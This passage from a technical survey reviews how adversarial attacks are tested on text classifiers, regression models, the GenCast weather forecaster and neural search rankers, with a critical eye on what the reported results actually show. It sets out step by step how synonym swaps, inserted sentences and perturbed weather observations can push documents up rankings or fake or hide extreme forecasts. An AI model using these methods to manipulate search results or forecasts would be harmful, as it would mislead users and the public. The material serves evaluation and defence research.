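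The adjustment is not enough. TextFooler, a word-swap attack that uses adjusted embeddings and also compares whole sentences, replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a film review, among other changes, and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but "baffling" is hardly praise, so the classifier may have been right both times. Checks on whole passages can also miss a change to one decisive word, because it may barely affect the embedding of a long text. Two medical leaflets that differ only in whether the dose is 5 mg or 50 mg will probably have almost identical embeddings.

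Perplexity, which measures how unlikely each word is according to a language model, and grammar checkers, which detect broken rules, test fluency rather than meaning. Both would accept a change from "a summer's day" to "a winter's day", which Morris and colleagues use as an example of altered meaning. Using a stronger neural network to measure similarity instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because that network may have the same weaknesses as the model under test, a difficulty Gilmer and colleagues note for images.

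### What people say about the edits

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They asked about meaning rather than similarity because people may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers set for a valid attack. In a separate test, people told real sentences from TextFooler's with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

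They then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, values they chose from human ratings, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews. The attack success rate against classifiers built on the language model BERT collapsed:

| Texts | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
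|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold mattered most. Removing it brought the success rate on the single sentences back up to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. With a threshold of 0.98, the stricter rules probably also rejected some good paraphrases. Even so, the original success rates reflect loose rules as much as fragile classifiers. Loose rules also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but under identical rules GeneticAttack's search found more adversarial examples, while using over 40 times as many queries.

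A more direct check is to have people do the model's task on both versions. *Double Perturbation* (2021) describes such a check on 100 successful attacks against sentiment classifiers. Annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences constructed by the attack. In the other 29%, the right answer may have changed along with the model's output. For a ranker, people would rate the document's relevance to the query before and after the edit, without being told which version is which. For a reward model, they would compare the edited answer with its competitor again.

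### Models that ignore changes that matter

A model that always outputs the same number would be useless, yet it would pass every test that penalizes changes in output. The unchanging model in the y = 2x example is a milder case. Tramèr and colleagues show that real classifiers can also fail in this way, which they call excessive invariance. An invariance adversarial example is a perturbation within the budget that changes the right label but not the model's output.

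They made such examples from handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original toward it within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. When the ℓ∞ budget let each pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

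One model tested on these images had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it away from the original label. On the automatic examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images that now showed a different digit.

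Training for robustness made this failure worse. On the examples that changed people's labels at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. Larger training budgets also made networks more vulnerable to these attacks. Slightly rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than the ordinary one.

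A robustness test therefore needs some changes that should move the output as well as some that shouldn't. For a reward model, a tester could insert a factual error into a good answer and check that the score falls. For a ranker, they could remove the sentence that answers the query and check that the page drops in the ranking.

### Who can change what

The right answer also depends on which part of the system the attacker can reach:

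| What changes | Who might change it | What happens to the right output |
|---|---|---|
| The query | A user who misspells or rephrases it | The order stays the same if the user wants the same thing |
| One candidate | The author of a page or the seller of a product | That item needs a new relevance judgment; the others keep theirs |
| The collection | Someone who can publish many pages | Old pages stay as relevant as before, but a better new page should outrank them |
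| A sensor reading | Someone with access to the device or its data feed | Nothing, if the quantity it measures is unchanged |

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research presented as security work should take its permitted changes from a real attacker. They distinguish five levels of freedom, from least to most:

- The altered input must be indistinguishable from a given original.
- It must preserve the original's content. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight.
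- It can be anything that looks genuine, such as a television advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant.
- It can be anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer can write any email that delivers the advertisement.
- It can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case for the first level, which is the closest match to the small-noise tests in most papers on defenses. Those papers often cite a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Robustness to small changes also may not carry over to the other levels. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit model by Mądry and colleagues that had withstood many attacks within its noise limit. When they altered only the background pixels, by any amount, its accuracy fell to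 0%, although the digits were still clear. Similarly, the tester chose the 25-word limit in the mixed ranking attack, and a real spammer can rewrite the whole page.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason to run worst-case tests even when no attacker exists. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Random testing could therefore hardly tell this system from one that never fails, but a deliberate search might. Carlini and colleagues accept that small-noise tests are a poor match for real threats and that passing one doesn't imply wider robustness. But they consider it almost certain that a model that fails under small noise will also fail under more realistic attacks. They still want a precise threat model, because a claim of robustness can't be disproved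 without one.

The two positions are closer than they appear, and Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers. Gilmer and colleagues also accept reasons other than security for studying small perturbations, but they object to presenting the results as protection against attackers. A tester who wants to claim that a search engine resists spammers should therefore let the attacker write whole pages. A tester looking for hidden faults in the ranker can keep the 25-word limit if people have checked whether the edited pages are still as irrelevant as before.

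## Testing regression models

Most attacks on regression models follow a gradient, as attacks on classifiers do, but they can use the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of a loss.

### One output

Suppose a model takes three features and returns one number, and its gradient at the input x is (2, −1, 0.5). The output rises by 2 for each unit added to the first feature, falls by 1 for each unit added to the second, and rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the third. For a small perturbation δ,

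f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃

Replacing the model with this approximation is called linearizing it. The worst perturbation then depends only on the kind of budget:

- **0.1 per feature (ℓ∞).** Move every feature by the full 0.1 in the direction of its sign, so δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The shift is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35.
- **0.1 in total Euclidean distance (ℓ2).** Move along the gradient itself, which has length √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29. The shift is 0.1 × 2.29 ≈ 0.23.
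- **0.1 in total, adding up the sizes of all the changes (ℓ1).** Spend everything on the most sensitive feature. The shift is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Reversing the sign of every feature's change lowers the output by the same amount. The shifts of 0.35 and 0.23 aren't directly comparable, because the per-feature perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.17. A Euclidean budget of that length would allow a shift of 0.40.

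These figures are predictions, so the tester still has to run the model on x + δ and record the actual shift. If the model is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, the tester can use projected gradient descent as with classifiers, recomputing the gradient at each step.

If a tester measures damage as the squared distance from the model's own clean output, a gradient attack can't start from the clean input, because the distance is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Balda and colleagues avoid this by starting from a random point within the budget. If the model has a single output, the tester can also drop the square, run one attack to raise the output and another to lower it, and keep the larger shift.

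### How much the error grows

Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, ran gradient attacks on small networks that predicted six quantities from tabular data. They treated adversarial examples as a symptom of numerical instability, the tendency of a calculation to turn small input differences into large output differences. Their attacker knew the whole model and could change each rescaled feature by up to 0.1 to increase the squared error.

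They also trained networks with a penalty for instability. During training, they sampled random points around each training input and compared the network's output at those points with its output at the original input. Some change in output is correct in regression, so they penalized only differences larger than the gap between the training input's true value and that of its nearest neighbor in the data.

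The table gives the mean squared error on test data, without an attack and under ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Predicted quantity | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders in a community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94.1 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
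| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Compressor wear | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Turbine wear | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

The house prices are in thousands of dollars, so the typical error (the square root of the table's figure) rose from about $3,800 to $7,000. With the penalty, it rose only to $5,000, and performance on clean data was almost as good as without it.

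The other rows are harder to interpret. The attack multiplied the ordinary network's error by 95 for turbine wear and by only 1.09 for murders, but the murder model was so inaccurate even without the attack that a large shift in its predictions would barely change the ratio. The penalty's apparent success on the murder data also comes mostly from better ordinary accuracy, since the clean error fell by a factor of seven. For turbine wear, the difference under attack between the networks with and without the penalty is well within the variation between training runs.

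On most datasets, a single gradient step raised the error nearly as much as ten steps. On house prices, the error was 48.3 after one step and 48.9 after ten. These small networks must therefore be close to linear within the perturbation budget. The malware model was an exception, with an error of 0.278 after one step and 0.322 after ten.

Nguyen and Raff assumed that perturbing an input didn't change its true value. They acknowledged that this isn't strictly correct, so part of each shift in the model's prediction may have been the right response.

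### Several outputs

When a model returns several numbers, each output has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per input. For a model with two inputs and two outputs, it might be

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 2 |

If both inputs rise by 0.071, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.1 and both outputs rise by 0.21, a combined shift of 0.3. If one input rises by 0.071 and the other falls by the same amount, the combined shift is 0.1. No direction gives a larger shift than the first, which is three times the length of the perturbation. This maximum ratio of 3 is the Jacobian's largest singular value, which replaces the gradient's length. Multiplying it by a Euclidean budget gives the largest shift in the linearized model's outputs.

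This is meaningful only if the outputs have comparable units. If one output is a temperature and the other a pressure in pascals, the pressure will dominate simply because its numbers are larger.

A per-feature budget is much harder. The worst perturbation moves every feature by the full budget, but the best sign for one feature depends on the signs of the others. With 20 features there are 524,288 combinations to compare, even when opposite combinations are counted once. Balda and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proposed shortcut takes the features in order of influence and gives each the sign that best agrees with the combined effect of the features already set. This is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

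The Jacobian can also take up too much memory. For a network that reproduces color images of 680 by 480 pixels, it would have about 960 billion entries. Attackers of large models therefore usually combine the outputs into one loss and follow its gradient, which avoids storing the Jacobian. Singular vectors, the input directions behind the singular values, are useful for attacking classifiers too. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations...*, use them to force the top classes into a chosen order.

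Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, built a Jacobian attack for tables of data at CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, and the company Thales. It has two steps:

1. Compute the most sensitive direction from the Jacobian, after scaling each input by how much it normally varies.
2. Try the perturbation and its mirror image on the real model, and keep the one that takes the output further from the true value.

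The attack was compared with random noise of the same size. The table gives the average distance between the model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs, with the perturbation limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.1.

| Predicted quantity | Inputs | Gaussian noise | Jacobian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Age of an abalone (a shellfish) | 8 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
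| Flight arrival estimate | 14 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 |

The attack raised the flight model's average error from 0.0092 to 0.0209, while the noise raised it only to 0.0096. But all four tasks have a single output, so each Jacobian has one row and its most sensitive direction is the gradient. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about models with many outputs.

Gupta and colleagues can also restrict the attack to some of the inputs. This is useful for tabular data, where a changed airline name would be obvious but a slightly different departure delay wouldn't. On the wine data, the restricted attack shifted the output slightly more than the attack on all inputs (0.13 against 0.12). The linear approximation probably missed some larger shifts, because an exact search over all inputs could leave any of them unchanged and would therefore do at least as well as the restricted attack under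 the same budget.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

A tester can also fix the shift instead of the budget and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. In the three-feature example, a rise of 0.2 needs a Euclidean change of 0.2/2.29 ≈ 0.087, or a change of 0.2/3.5 ≈ 0.057 in every feature.

For models that aren't linear, Meng and colleagues adapted a well-known attack on classifiers by Carlini and Wagner and called the result CW-R. It minimizes

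‖δ‖₂ + c · max(f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0)

where t is the target rise. The first term is the size of the perturbation and the second is a penalty for falling short of the target. Once the output has risen by t, the penalty is zero and only the size matters. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a value for c, which sets how much the penalty counts.
2. Reduce the whole expression by gradient descent, and save the smallest perturbation so far that reaches the target.
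3. Lower c if the attack reached the target and raise it if not, then repeat.

The search over c is necessary because a poorly chosen value can make the attack fail. In the linear example, each unit of distance adds 1 to the first term and removes 2.29c from the second. If c is below 0.44, any perturbation adds more to the first term than it removes from the second, so the best choice is no perturbation. A tester who fixed c at 0.1 would wrongly conclude that the target could not be reached.

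Meng and colleagues tested CW-R on the brain-signal models described earlier, which estimated drowsiness for 15 drivers and reaction time for 17 people. They also ran an iterative gradient-sign attack with the same penalty. When the goal was to raise the output by 0.2, both attacks succeeded on about 99% of inputs or more. On a neural network that estimated drowsiness for drivers whose data it had trained on, CW-R raised the average output by 0.200 with perturbations of average length 0.59, while the sign attack raised it by 0.245 with perturbations of average length 1.73. CW-R's perturbations were shorter partly because it minimizes Euclidean length and the sign attack doesn't.

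Random noise with a length of 1.87 never reached the target on that network, and noise also had a 0% success rate on every other model and data set. The number of inputs probably explains why noise did so much worse here than on the power plant data. The sign attack could change each value by at most 0.03, so a perturbation with a length of 1.73 needs more than 3,300 values. With that many values, the effects of random changes almost entirely cancel. The power plant model has only four inputs, so random changes cancel much less, and noise achieved about a third of the attack's shift.

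### Fog on the road

The fog study by Machiraju and Balasubramanian also set a target shift, but the change it allowed was large and visible. They trained an image generator to turn photographs of clear roads into foggy ones, and added a term to its training loss that rewarded it for changing a steering model's output:

θ − |f(foggy image) − f(clear image)|

with θ set to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The generator had to make the fog look like real fog from photographs of Zurich while also misleading the steering model.

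Unlike the penalty in CW-R, this term keeps falling after the shift passes θ, so training always rewards the generator for misleading the model more. When Machiraju and Balasubramanian set θ to 0, the term soon dominated training and the images deteriorated. A penalty that stopped falling at zero would probably have avoided this.

One study tested adversarial fog on two steering models, AutoPilot and Comma AI. Compared with fog from a generator trained without the adversarial term, it moved AutoPilot's output by 1.09 radians on average and Comma AI's by 0.76. This comparison is the most informative in the study because it separates the effect of searching for harmful fog from that of ordinary fog. Compared with clear images, the shifts were 1.81 and 1.88 radians, and training the models on foggy images reduced them to 0.17 and 0.20. A stricter test would train a new generator against the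 retrained models, since a model can learn to handle one generator's fog without becoming robust to others.

The study assumes that fog doesn't change the correct steering angle. That is reasonable if the road is still visible, but the only human check was whether the images looked real, and ten people judged about 48% of them realistic. Nobody asked them which way they would steer, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the generator sometimes blurred or redrew the road.

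### An attack on a weather forecast

Weather models have far more inputs and outputs than any of these. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that had outperformed the best traditional system at forecasting everyday and extreme weather. GenCast takes two successive states of the global atmosphere and predicts the next one, 12 hours later. Each state has more than 5 million values, such as temperatures and wind speeds at points on a grid. To forecast further ahead, GenCast uses its predictions as new inputs.

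GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts each prediction from random noise and cleans it up in 40 steps, so two runs on the same input give different forecasts. Forecasters use this to produce a range of possible outcomes. GenCast is difficult to attack because calculating the gradient through all the steps takes too much computation, and a perturbation that works for one random start may fail for the next.

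Imgrund and colleagues solved both by replacing the 40 steps with two, one starting at a randomly chosen high noise level and one at a low level. They assumed that the attacker had GenCast's parameters, which is realistic because the leading weather models are public. The attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a place, a time two days ahead and a goal, such as the highest possible wind speed around London.
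2. Run the shortened forecast and compute the gradient of the goal with respect to both input states.
3. Move the inputs along the gradient, keeping some momentum from earlier steps.
4. For each weather variable, subtract the average change over the globe, and shrink the perturbation if its standard deviation exceeds the budget.
5. Repeat 50 times with smaller and smaller steps, then test the result on the full model, using the median of five forecasts.

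The budget in step 4 limits the typical change over the whole grid but doesn't cap the change at any single point. The grid has 65,160 points, so in principle one point could change by about 255 (the square root of 65,160) times the budget if the others hardly changed.

The researchers picked 100 of the world's 1,000 largest population centers and a random time in 2022 for each. They counted a forecast as extreme if its deviation exceeded a worldwide threshold, based on the 99th percentile of each year's largest departures from normal weather.

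| | Average noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average shift at the largest budget (0.25%) | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

A wind speed increase of 30.7 m/s, averaged over 12 hours, is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, did much worse. Of the two, only DP-Attacker reached any of the thresholds within the budget, and only for temperature. Replacing the new approximation with the single-step one from GenCast's training reduced the attack's shift to 59% of its full size for wind and 34% for rain. As with classifiers, a weaker search would have made the model look more robust.

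The attack could also hide real events. In forecasts starting from data two and a half days before the peak, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region, erased the European heat wave of 2006 and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. Because these three cases were selected, they show that hiding an event is possible but don't give a success rate. The altered heat-wave forecast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which a forecaster would probably question.

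Two other attacks from 2025, FABLE and WAAPO, also search for small input changes that steer a learned weather model toward a forecast the attacker chooses.

### How small and how realistic the change was

In the experiments by Imgrund and colleagues, the attack could alter every variable at every grid point. They summarize it as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, about what one satellite contributes, but the percentage describes the amount of added noise. They reasoned that because about 100 satellites feed the European forecasting system, one satellite accounts on average for more than 1% of the total observation error, and they set a lower limit of 0.25% to be cautious.

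The meaning of the 0.25% isn't entirely clear. Read literally, it is the standard deviation of the added noise as a percentage of the usual error in the input. It could also mean that the total error grows by 0.25%. Because the variances of independent errors add, this second reading would allow a perturbation of √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 7% of the usual error, almost 30 times as large as the first.

The detection results fit the larger figure better. The researchers used a chi-square test, which checks whether the data's variance is higher than normal, and assumed that the defender knew the normal variance exactly. With 5 million values, such a test can measure the variance to within about 0.06%. Under the literal reading, an attack at the full budget would raise the variance by less than 0.001%, which is too little for the test to detect. Yet the test detected 46% of DP-Attacker's temperature attacks,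 which on average needed less than the full budget. Under either reading, the perturbation is smaller than the errors already in the data.

The low detection rates show that the total amount of noise is not a reliable sign of an attack. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection isn't viable, but a variance test ignores the pattern of the changes. Adversarial perturbations have a structure that random errors lack, and a test that compared neighboring points, or wind with pressure, might detect it.

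A real attacker would also face obstacles that the experiment left out. The attack changed the finished grid, but a satellite operator controls only raw observations, which weather centers combine with other data and a previous forecast. Centers issue new forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it. The attack would be much harder without the model's parameters. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries, a low number for a black-box attack, would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

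### Whether a physical model would diverge too

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state grow until two forecasts no longer resemble each other. A good weather model should therefore be sensitive to its input. Before treating GenCast's large shifts as a fault in learned models, a tester has to check whether a traditional physics-based model would respond the same way to the same altered input.

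Whether a physical model would diverge as much matters less for the security question. As with the tampered thermometer reading, the correct forecast hasn't changed, so any shift in the forecast is an error whatever kind of model produced it. But Imgrund and colleagues also argue that machine learning introduces a new vulnerability. That claim depends on physical models diverging less, since going back to one would otherwise give no protection. They didn't test this, because they didn't run a physical model on the altered inputs.

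There are reasons to expect physical models to have weak points too. Meteorologists have looked for them for decades, using the same mathematics as the Jacobian attack. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has long used singular vectors of a linearized physical model to choose the starting changes for its ensemble forecasts, because these changes grow fastest. Any model's vulnerability also depends on the size of its input. GenCast's two input states contain over 10 million values. In a linear model with that many equally important inputs, a coordinated change has about 3,200 times the effect of a typical random change of the same size. This could explain why ordinary measurement errors don't ruin forecasts but a smaller, deliberate perturbation can.

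Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, made very small changes to the starting state of Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model. Such changes grow very fast at first in physical models, but they didn't in Pangu-Weather, so someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that there is no fixed limit to how far ahead we can predict the weather. When the changes were as large as today's real uncertainty about the starting state, Pangu-Weather roughly agreed with the physical models.

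This finding and the GenCast result come from different models, but both could be true of a single model, even though one model reacted too little to tiny changes and the other reacted enormously. Imgrund and colleagues searched for the most damaging change, which Selz and Craig didn't do. A model can shrink almost every small change and still greatly magnify a few. Most singular values of its Jacobian would then be too small, and the largest would be too big. A random change spread over millions of dimensions would almost never line up with the few sensitive directions, but a gradient attack would target them.

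If GenCast is like this, its response to the attack isn't the atmosphere's chaos faithfully reproduced. Selz and Craig's result makes that more plausible but doesn't establish it, because they tested a different model with a different kind of change. A direct test would start GenCast and a physical model from the same state and give both of them three altered versions:

| Input | What it would show |
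|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size as the attack | How much each model magnifies a typical small change |
| The perturbation built against GenCast | Whether the physical model shares GenCast's sensitive direction |
| A perturbation built against the physical model | How far the physical model moves in its own worst case |

The last input is needed for a fair comparison. A perturbation designed for GenCast will be most effective against GenCast, so a physical model unaffected by it might still be just as vulnerable to a different perturbation. Attacking a physical model is feasible because weather centers already compute gradients through some of these models when they combine observations into a starting state.

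The result would also matter for one of the defenses that Imgrund and colleagues discuss, running a physical model whenever GenCast predicts extreme weather. This can expose a false alarm only if the physical model doesn't produce the same wrong forecast. It would not help when an attack hides a hurricane, because a forecast of calm weather would never trigger the check.

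## Testing search rankers for documents and images

To attack a text ranker, testers try out edits to a document and see how each one changes the order of the results. They can't add a little numerical noise to the text because a word can't change by 0.01.

### Pushing a good document down

In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) asked whether changing one to five words in a relevant document could push it below irrelevant ones. They tested three neural rankers, DRMM, Duet and KNRM. The attacker could see each document's score but not the ranker's parameters.

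If F(q, d) is the ranker's score for document d and query q, and d′ is the altered document, the basic attack is

minimize F(q, d′), where d′ differs from d in at most c words

Raval and Verma compared three versions:

- **Unrestricted.** The attack lowers the score and may use any replacement word.
- **Close words.** The attack also has to keep each replacement close to the original word, as measured by the distance between their embeddings.
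- **Protected query words.** The attack pays a penalty only for changing words that also appear in the query.

They searched for edits with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and error:

1. Start with 500 random edits, each of which specifies which words to change and by how much to move their embeddings.
2. Create new edits by taking an existing one and adding a multiple of the difference between two others.
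3. Score the edited documents and keep the 500 best edits.
4. Repeat up to 100 times.

This test may require the ranker to score about 50,000 versions of each document. Search engines usually show outsiders only the order of the results, not the scores, so the test is more useful for developers checking their own ranker than for simulating a spammer's attack.

The test queries came from two standard collections, about 240 from WikiQA and 220 from MS MARCO. Each query had a list of 5 relevant and 45 irrelevant passages. Raval and Verma attacked only the relevant passages that a ranker had placed in its top five results.

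By changing one word, the unrestricted attack lowered every attacked passage by at least one place, for every ranker on both collections. On MS MARCO, it lowered 87% of passages by five or more places for Duet and 89% for KNRM, but only 11% for DRMM. On WikiQA, the figures were between 13% and 27%, and Raval and Verma suggest that the attack had fewer options there because the answers are shorter. Their baseline, which replaced a random word with the word most similar to it, lowered between 50% and 67% of passages by at least one place, but no more than 2% by five or more.

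The claim that every passage fell is less impressive than it sounds. Against DRMM on WikiQA, the close-words attack lowered 93% of passages by at least one place, yet on average a passage fell behind only 0.014 irrelevant ones, so at most 1.4% of passages fell behind any irrelevant passage. Since 45 of the 50 passages in each list were irrelevant, it is hard to see how so many others could have lost a place. The numbers would make sense if Raval and Verma left the original passage in the list, because any drop in score would then put the altered copy below it. In that case, the 100% means only that the attack always lowered the score at least a little. The five-place figures and the number of irrelevant passages that overtook the altered one are better evidence of the attack's effect.

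### Which of the drops were mistakes

When a passage loses a word from the query, a lower rank may be correct. The unrestricted attack changed query words in 65% of the MS MARCO passages for DRMM, but in far fewer for the other two rankers. The table gives the results on MS MARCO with one word changed. The last three columns show the average number of irrelevant passages that overtook the altered one.

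| Ranker | Unrestricted attack changed a query word | Overtaken, unrestricted | Overtaken, protected query words | Overtaken, close words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 65% | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Duet | 11% | 8.1 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| KNRM | 2% | 11.5 | 11.1 | 6.2 |

Protecting the query words removed more than half of the already small effect on DRMM. It made little difference to Duet and KNRM, so most of their drops had some other cause.

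But an attack can leave every query word in place and still remove the answer. One test query asks how many books the Protestant Bible contains, and replacing "sixty-six" in the passage would make its answer wrong. The close-words version gives some protection against this, although words with similar embeddings can still have opposite meanings. Only KNRM still failed badly under that version, so KNRM's results are the strongest evidence of a real fault.

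Raval and Verma compared embeddings of the whole original and altered texts and found a cosine similarity of about 0.97 after one change. Such a measure barely changes when a text loses one decisive word, and nobody read the altered passages to check whether they still answered the query.

The attack also reduced precision over the first five results, by 59% for Duet, 53% for KNRM and 5% for DRMM. Because DRMM was the most precise ranker on MS MARCO before the attack, Raval and Verma suggest that more accurate rankers are harder to fool. They also cite WikiQA, where the attack hurt DRMM the most. But the three rankers' precision on WikiQA was too close to say that one was better than another (0.204, 0.207 and 0.22), so the suggestion rests on three models and one collection.

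### Pushing a document up with synonyms

Few people can edit a competitor's web page, so a more realistic attacker is someone who wants their own page to rise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, designed an attack for this case. Their attacker sees only the order of the results and may replace words with synonyms, up to 50 in a web document or 20 in a short passage. The attack works as follows:

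1. Send queries to the target ranker and train a substitute on its answers, treating the first result as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant.
2. Use the substitute's gradients to find the words that most affect the document's position.
3. Move the embeddings of those words in the direction that should raise the document.
4. For each word, choose the synonym closest to the new embedding, and keep it only if the target ranks the document higher.

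For each of 200 queries, Wu and colleagues attacked nine documents ranked between 11th and 100th, counting any rise in rank as a success. The attack succeeded on 96.7% of web documents and 91.4% of passages against the main target, a ranker built on BERT. It succeeded about as often on web documents against two older designs (96.1% and 95.7%).

An old spam technique, overwriting part of the text with words from the query, did about as well, raising the rank of 93.1% of documents and 99.5% of passages. Even replacing the first 50 words with random words raised the rank of 65.9% of web documents, so a rise of any size is clearly easy to achieve.

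Step 4 makes the success criterion even easier to meet. The attacker gets up to 50 attempts, keeps only the ones that help, and needs a rise of just one place. If each synonym had an independent 7% chance of helping, at least one would succeed for 97% of documents.

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the attack's success depends mostly on this trial and error. On web documents, the success rate fell only to 94.7% when they moved the embeddings in random directions instead of along the gradient, and to 86.1% when they chose the words at random. It fell to 39.6% when they replaced all the chosen words at once, without requiring synonyms or checking each change against the target. Giving the attacker the target's real gradients barely helped (96.8%). Developers who test their own ranker could probably skip the substitute model and try synonyms directly.

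The attack does make less conspicuous edits than query-word spam. It changed 4.0% of the words in a web document, compared with 12.8% for the spam. Three people judged 85% of the attack's documents to be untouched, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the spam. A spam detector at its strictest setting flagged 19.2% of the attack's documents and 99.4% of the spam. Wu and colleagues don't say how many ordinary documents the detector flagged at that setting, so the 19.2% could include pages it would have flagged before they were altered.

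### Any rise compared with reaching the first page

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on the same passages, using both a loose and a strict definition of success. For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, it used five passages from positions 51 to 100 and the last five in a list of 1,000. The attacks targeted a cross-encoder, a ranker that reads the query and passage together.

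The simplest attack puts the query at the front of the passage. PAT and Brittle-BERT put a short string there, chosen using a substitute ranker. IDEM and EMPRA insert a generated sentence. Two other attacks use a language model to rewrite the passage. One gives GPT-4 a single instruction, and the other, AttChain, works in several rounds with higher-ranked passages as a guide. PRADA replaces up to 20 words.

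In the table, attacks that need a ranker to guide them use a substitute trained on the target's outputs for 6,837 queries. For the last column, two people judged a separate sample of 32 passages per attack.

| Attack | Rose at all, from 51–100 | Reached top ten, from 51–100 | Reached top ten, from 996–1,000 | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 75% |
| PRADA | 77.9% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 52% |
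| PAT | 89.6% | 30.6% | 6.2% | 41% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 94.1% | 65.0% | 28.7% | 66% |
| AttChain | 99.8% | 78.2% | 55.8% | 55% |
| Brittle-BERT | 98.7% | 81.3% | 61.5% | 16% |
| Query at the front | 100.0% | 86.9% | 47.8% | 47% |
| IDEM | 99.7% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 55% |
| EMPRA | 99.9% | 95.6% | 64.9% | 58% |

PRADA raised more than three-quarters of the passages but put only 3.5% of them in the top ten. The average gain was 23 places, which would move a passage from 75th only to 52nd. The strongest attacks raised similar shares of passages but differed more in the share they put in the top ten.

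Counting any rise in rank as a success can make a useless attack look half successful. When PAT used a publicly available ranker as its guide instead of the substitute, 51.1% of passages rose, about as many as would rise by chance, and the average gain was only two places.

PRADA's 77.9% is also well below the 91.4% that Wu and colleagues reported for passages. The two tests used different targets and starting positions. Bigdeli and colleagues may also have used the substitute, rather than the target, to choose which synonyms to keep, which would remove the trial and error the attack depends on.

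### Where the 96% comes from

EMPRA generates and chooses its sentence as follows:

1. Convert each sentence of the passage into an embedding.
2. Move the embedding toward an "anchor", which is the query, the top-ranked passage, or the sentence in that top passage most similar to the one being changed.
3. Convert the result back into words with a model that turns embeddings into text.
4. Try the new sentences at every position in the passage, score each version for relevance and coherence, and choose the one with the best combined score.

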